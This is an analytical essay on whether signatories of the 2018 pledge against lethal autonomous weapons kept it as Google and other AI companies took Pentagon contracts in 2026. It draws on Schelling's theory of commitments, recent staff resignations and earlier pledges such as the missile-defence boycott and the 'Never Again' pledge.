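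Russell agreed to try if he had time. On stage that day he called the Pentagon's conduct an "extortion racket". In a show of hands, the people there voted almost unanimously for the association to back Anthropic's right to do business. The organisers promised to poll members. According to Turner, Russell was to sign a statement for the association if two-thirds agreed, and a personal one if they didn't. The poll never took place and neither statement appeared. Mark Nitzberg, the association's interim executive director, first told Turner that the association would have to act after the deadline, and later that Anthropic had already stood firm.

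This is Turner's account, and it gives Russell's and Bengio's reasons only secondhand or not at all. If Turner's facts are right, the association broke a promise to its members, and it is fair to criticize it for that. It is also fair for Turner to be disappointed that Russell, who has given hundreds of talks against autonomous weapons, did so little when a company was under pressure to help supply them. But neither criticism concerns the pledge, because its signatories did not promise to speak up whenever someone else was about to supply such a weapon.

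Counting silence as "support" would stretch the word too far, even if influential people make a bad deal easier by saying nothing. It would put nearly every signatory in breach, including logic professors who have no contact with the Pentagon, and make the pledge impossible to keep, because there is always another contract to denounce. Russell and Bengio evidently still hold the view they signed in 2018. Turner doesn't accuse either of breaking the pledge, and he notes that both signed a call in September 2025 for an international ban on uses of AI that included lethal autonomous weapons.

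### Why there is no compliance rate

The table below covers nine signatories, counting Google DeepMind and its three best-known people separately. They make up fewer than one in 500 of the entries on the Future of Life Institute's page. They are a poor sample because they attracted attention by being famous or by doing work connected to the Pentagon, so nobody can infer from them what share of all signatories kept the pledge.

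The signatories' page lists names and affiliations, many of them years out of date (Suleyman still appears as a co-founder of DeepMind), but not what anyone did after signing. It also has no column for withdrawals, so the total would still include anyone who has since changed their mind. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave signatories a serious reason to reconsider, since drones became central to a democracy's defence.

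A bigger obstacle is that most signatories have probably never had the chance to break the pledge. The organisations that signed include Everdrone and the Shadow Robot Company, which make relevant kinds of machine, but also the Sisters of St. Francis and Peace Movement Aotearoa, which are unlikely to be offered weapons work. Suppose that 5,000 people sign a pledge, 50 of them are later offered work on autonomous weapons, and 10 accept. The compliance rate would be 99.8 per cent among all signatories but 80 per cent among those who received offers. The second figure is the informative one, but calculating it would require finding out who received offers, many of which would be secret.

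An auditor could start with the signatories who work in robotics, drones and computer vision, find out where they have worked since signing, and ask them whether they kept the pledge. Even if most of them replied, the audit would miss those with the most to hide.

In the table, "untested" means the signatory had no known opportunity to be involved with such a weapon, and "open" means the answer depends on the details of contracts or sales.

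| Signatory | Conduct | Strongest case for breach | Strongest case against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | SpaceX and xAI reportedly entered the drone-swarm contest | He controls companies developing attack software that may choose its own targets | An operator may still choose every target, and the companies may not have reached the later phases | Disputed |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Leads AI work at Microsoft, which supplies AI on classified networks | His teams may be improving models that the Pentagon can use in such weapons | Microsoft also sells other companies' models, and a general model is not a weapon | Open |
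| Clearpath Robotics | Sells mobile robots that customers can adapt | It would be in breach if it knowingly supplied platforms for autonomous weapons | Military sales for transport or mine clearance are consistent with the pledge | Open |
| Stuart Russell | Criticised the Pentagon on stage but issued no written statement | Silence from a leading campaigner made it easier for companies to give in | The signatories promised to abstain, and he had no part in any weapon | Untested |
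| Yoshua Bengio | Declined to make a statement | As for Russell | As for Russell | Untested |
| Google's signatories | – | – | – | Disputed |

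## Whether a public pledge makes a threat to resign credible

The 2018 pledge doesn't mention resigning. But before Google signed the classified deal, Turner reasoned that Dean could not keep the pledge and stay at a company that accepted any-lawful-use terms, so "in a sense" Dean had already agreed to quit. If Google's leaders had believed this too, they would have had to weigh the contract against losing Dean, but there is no public sign that they did.

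### How a promise can back up a threat

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it. An engineer who tells an employer "drop this contract or I quit" will lose a salary by quitting, and once the employer has signed, quitting comes too late to prevent anything. An employer who sees this can ignore the threat. Schelling's solution is for people to arrange beforehand to suffer if they back down. A public promise to resign puts the engineer's reputation at risk, but it influences the employer only if backing down would hurt the engineer more than leaving.

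In an invented example with arbitrary units, a signatory who leaves loses 10 in pay, shares and friendships, while one who stays loses 30 in reputation if other people see staying as a plain breach of the pledge. With a vague trigger, the chance that they see it that way is only 20 per cent. The expected loss from staying is then 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than 10, so the signatory stays. A precise trigger raises the chance to 80 per cent and the expected loss to 24, so the signatory leaves. The losses from staying and leaving are equal when the chance is one in three.

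The employer can do the same calculation, and can also compare the value of the contract with the cost of losing the employee. If the contract is worth 50 and the departure would cost the company only 5, the contract is still worth signing, so even a perfectly credible threat makes no difference.

How much a signatory would lose by leaving matters as much as the pledge's wording. A signatory who would forfeit a large block of shares might lose 25, and then even the precise trigger would not make the threat credible. If a rival offered the same job at the same pay, the loss might be 2, and the vague trigger would be enough. The example leaves out conscience, which makes some people leave when nobody would have blamed them for staying. It also uses a fixed reputational loss, although people who break a promise alongside thousands of others probably lose less than people who break it alone.

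In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling used the term "salami tactics" for getting around a commitment by crossing a line in steps too small to provoke the threatened response. Google's military work grew in this way, whether or not anyone planned it. A contract for prototypes came first, then AI agents on unclassified systems, then the classified deal. A signatory waiting for an obvious moment to object would have struggled to find one before April 2026.

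### The argument over resignation pledges

One argument that such pledges are empty talk is that signing requires very little, which in 2018 meant entering a name on a web form. Turner adds that signatories who stay while their company sells unrestricted AI to a military teach "every counterparty" that they won't act even when their clearest limit is crossed, which makes their next commitment less credible. In the example, each unpunished breach lowers the 30. A defender could reply that nobody has established a breach at Google, but an employer can judge whether to fear the next pledge by who stayed, without settling what "support" means.

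Supporters of the pledge can argue that shame helps enforce it. Bengio told the Guardian in 2018 that public shaming, along with treaties, had worked against landmines, since American companies stopped making them even though the United States never joined the ban. The landmine campaign had a treaty behind it and the pledge does not, so the comparison somewhat overstates the pledge's strength. Still, colleagues and reporters can hold a signatory to the pledge. Turner could ask Dean to act on what Dean had signed, which he could not have asked of an executive who had never signed anything. That also gives cautious executives a reason not to sign.

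Others think better-designed pledges can work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal, describes a conditional pledge for staff worried about the race to build more capable AI. Each signatory would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at every leading laboratory signed the same promise. They could take a sabbatical or unpaid leave, or keep coming to work but do only safety research. A website would verify their employment and publish running totals with the companies' names disguised, and would reveal the signatories only once enough had joined.

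This deals with the fear of acting alone, and a pause is a smaller sacrifice than a resignation. One weakness as a threat is that an employer that sees "Org. B: 98" can't tell whether the 98 are its own staff, let alone whether they include anyone it needs. The proposal also concedes that signatories might lose their jobs, that foreign staff in the United States might have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, and that no method of checking a work email address is free of risk. Its trigger is a number of signatures, so it would not commit anyone to react to a particular contract.

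The main argument against promising to leave is that people inside a company can influence it. Hassabis told a biographer that he wanted a seat "at the table" so he could help decide safety issues when they came up. Someone who resigns gives up that seat and any bargaining power just when the dispute matters most. Someone who has publicly promised to resign may also find that managers stop telling them about sensitive contracts.

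Turner doesn't defend the seat-at-the-table argument, but he doesn't trust pledges either. He concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm" and wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve and eventually legislation. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies also turned to government, asking Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Like the signatories of the 2015 and 2017 open letters, they were asking someone else to act.

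### Turner's campaign

Turner began in January 2026 with a different aim. Federal officers had killed two people, and he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration agencies responsible. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI companies depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He first thought ten of those people might be enough, then decided that he might need only Dean, who had publicly criticised the agencies.

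Dean was Google's 30th employee, and Turner thought losing him would be "a disaster for the company". In Schelling's terms, Turner was looking for someone whose departure would hurt Google more than losing the contract.

Turner had another reason to rely on one person. If several senior employees threatened to leave together, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would only have to divide them to defeat the threat. Turner imagined him offering retention bonuses of $15 million. Once a few people accepted, the rest would not know who was still committed, and each would doubt that quitting alone could achieve anything. Several senior employees did signal that they would back Dean if he confronted Pichai, but the plan did not depend on them.

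As the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic peaked in late February, Turner organised a petition to Dean. About 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google Research signed it within a day or two. On 17 March he had lunch with Dean and suggested that Dean lead a new body to review government contracts. Dean didn't take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google would never agree to terms allowing any lawful use.

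Just before the deal, about 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified AI work. Turner signed too, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had around 1,000 signatures by early May, and that some colleagues had never heard of it because Google had said so little internally about the deal. Turner learned that Google had signed the deal from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

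Turner thinks a threat to leave would have won at least some binding provisions, so he guesses that Dean never made one. This inference is shaky because Turner also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused the terms he drafted, so Google may have had to choose between this deal and no deal. If Dean did threaten to leave and the threat failed, outsiders would see the same outcome as if he had never made it.

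Google's leaders could see a list of names, but neither the petition nor the letter appears to have committed anyone to resign, so there was no stated consequence for ignoring them. The events at Google in 2026 are therefore good evidence that a general pledge and a large petition can fail even in combination, but poor evidence about resignation pledges, because no signatory is on record as having made one.

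### Who resigned

Turner left in June with no other job. At the time he knew of one other person who had quit over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director for Android platform security. TechRadar's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* reports that Mayrhofer told colleagues his decision to quit had become "unavoidable" after Google let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) reports that he also objected to Google's retreat from earlier environmental and ethical commitments.

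Two more researchers left Google DeepMind in October. Biddle reports that Sofia Liguori, an engineer who worked on routing electricity through power grids, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the April deal. She resigned six months later over Google's contracts with the United States and Israel.

In April, Andreas Kirsch wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work at Google, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. When he resigned, he told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in military and classified settings, according to a Chinese account of the BBC's report, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work") (王, 2026). Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), which also draws on the BBC, mentions other employees who were leaving.

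There is no public record that any of these four signed the pledge. Turner writes about the signatories at length without claiming to be one. Hassabis and Legg, who did sign, stayed at Google. Dean left in August without giving the deal as a reason. So the people known to have left over military work apparently acted from conscience without being bound by the pledge, and the best-known signatories did not publicly leave over that work. Four resignations are too few to prove much, and senior signatories may have believed they could do more by staying. But the pattern fits the view that the pledge put little pressure on anyone.

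Those who resigned gave up more than their salaries. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, her contract barred her from criticising Google for the rest of her life, but she spoke anyway. According to Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, she then helped to force a U-turn on gagging former staff. Such clauses weaken resignation as a public act, because outsiders learn little from a departure when nobody is allowed to explain it.

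Employees who hold shares can lose even more money by resigning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over the safety of AI in general, quit two months before any of his equity would have vested. His resignation post had more than 115 million views. A threat to resign is hard to believe when it would mean such a loss, but the loss makes the actual departure more persuasive, since Coxon no longer stood to gain from Anthropic's success.

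### When staff pressure has worked

Google's employees had successfully opposed a Pentagon contract before. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reported that about 4,000 of them signed a letter to Pichai against Project Maven in April 2018, and that Google then decided not to renew the contract. Several employees resigned. They had a much easier target than Turner did, because Google could abandon one specific contract by letting it expire, and everyone could see whether it had.

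The *open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (May 2018) asked the company to end its Maven contract and to promise that it would "neither participate in nor support" making, selling or using autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's pledge has almost the same wording as that promise, but it contains no demand about a particular contract, which was the part of the letter that outsiders could most easily check.

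Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that by 2026 layoffs had weakened employees and companies hoped AI might replace engineers. She also said that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. According to the article, Google could also now say that its competitors had accepted similar terms and that refusing carried serious legal and business risks. Google therefore had less to lose from resignations than before, and more to lose from turning down the contract.

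The earlier protest still had an effect. In March 2026 the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the 2018 contract. The court brief supporting Anthropic, which Dean and other Google employees signed, added to their concern. Some officials worried that Google might back out again even if it agreed to broad use of its AI.

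The customer's wariness is the best evidence that staff action can influence a customer as well as an employer. It may have helped to delay the deal, but Google signed less than six weeks later. The wariness could even have worked against the protesters, because a customer that fears a supplier will back out has a reason to insist on terms that deny the supplier a veto. Nobody has shown that this happened here.

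OpenAI's staff and customers had slightly more effect that spring. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of the company's robotics team, resigned on "principle" over its Pentagon agreement, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). Nolan reports that customers boycotted ChatGPT and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. One resignation could hardly have brought about that response alone. Customers outnumbered robotics leaders and could leave without giving up a salary.

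### Three other promises

In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to shoot down nuclear missiles. Signatories promised not to seek or accept its research money. By May 1986, about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments.

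The "Never Again" pledge of December 2016 came from technology workers who feared that the incoming Trump administration would build a registry of Muslims. More than 2,800 people signed it, refusing to help create government databases that targeted people by race, religion or national origin. They promised to resign if their employers forced them to misuse data in this way and they could not stop it any other way.

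In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned.

| Promise | Trigger | Deadline | Outside job offers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence boycott | A chance to take the programme's money | None | Unnecessary, as signatories kept their university posts | The programme continued with other researchers |
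| "Never Again" | An employer forces the signatory to misuse data | None | None arranged | No Muslim registry followed, so the promise to resign had no clear test |
| OpenAI letter | The board refuses to resign and reinstate Altman | "Imminently" | Microsoft had jobs for everyone | Altman returned within five days of his dismissal |

The missile-defence boycott had the clearest rule for an individual to follow. The promise was credible because a physicist knows whether she has applied for a grant, and keeping it meant giving up some funding but not her job. However, the boycott put limited pressure on the government, which still had more applications than it could fund.

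"Never Again" came closest to a true resignation pledge, since it specified both an event and a response. Several large technology companies, including Google, soon said they would not help build a Muslim registry. The pledge may have encouraged them, but so did the press, and they gave up little by refusing a contract that nobody had offered. The promise to resign also covered only signatories who were "forced" to do the work, so it did not apply if an employer gave the work to someone else.

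OpenAI's staff quickly won Altman's return, even though their letter said only that they "may" resign. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they would have lost almost nothing by leaving, and their departure would have left the company with hardly any employees. Many also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares. The threat already suited their interests, so they didn't need a pledge to hold them to it. Employees who object to a military contract seldom have this advantage, because the contract usually raises the value of their shares.

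A pledge suited to Google in 2026 would also have had to work while the contract's terms were secret. Google has never published them, so a promise to leave "if the contract allows autonomous weapons" would have been difficult to apply. Signatories could instead have promised to hand in their notice within 30 days of any classified deal unless Google published a binding ban on using its models to attack people without human approval. Everyone would then have known by the end of May who had kept the promise. But some people might have resigned over a contract whose secret terms were acceptable.

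Precise wording would not have made the signatories more valuable to Google. If Turner was right about how easily Google could replace them, a hundred engineers might have resigned on time and changed nothing. A dozen leaders of Gemini would have had more leverage. They could have adopted the conditional proposal's rule that nobody is committed until enough others have joined, then published their names so that it would be obvious if anyone had accepted a bonus to stay. But they would also have had the most shares and influence to give up, so they would have been the hardest to persuade to sign.
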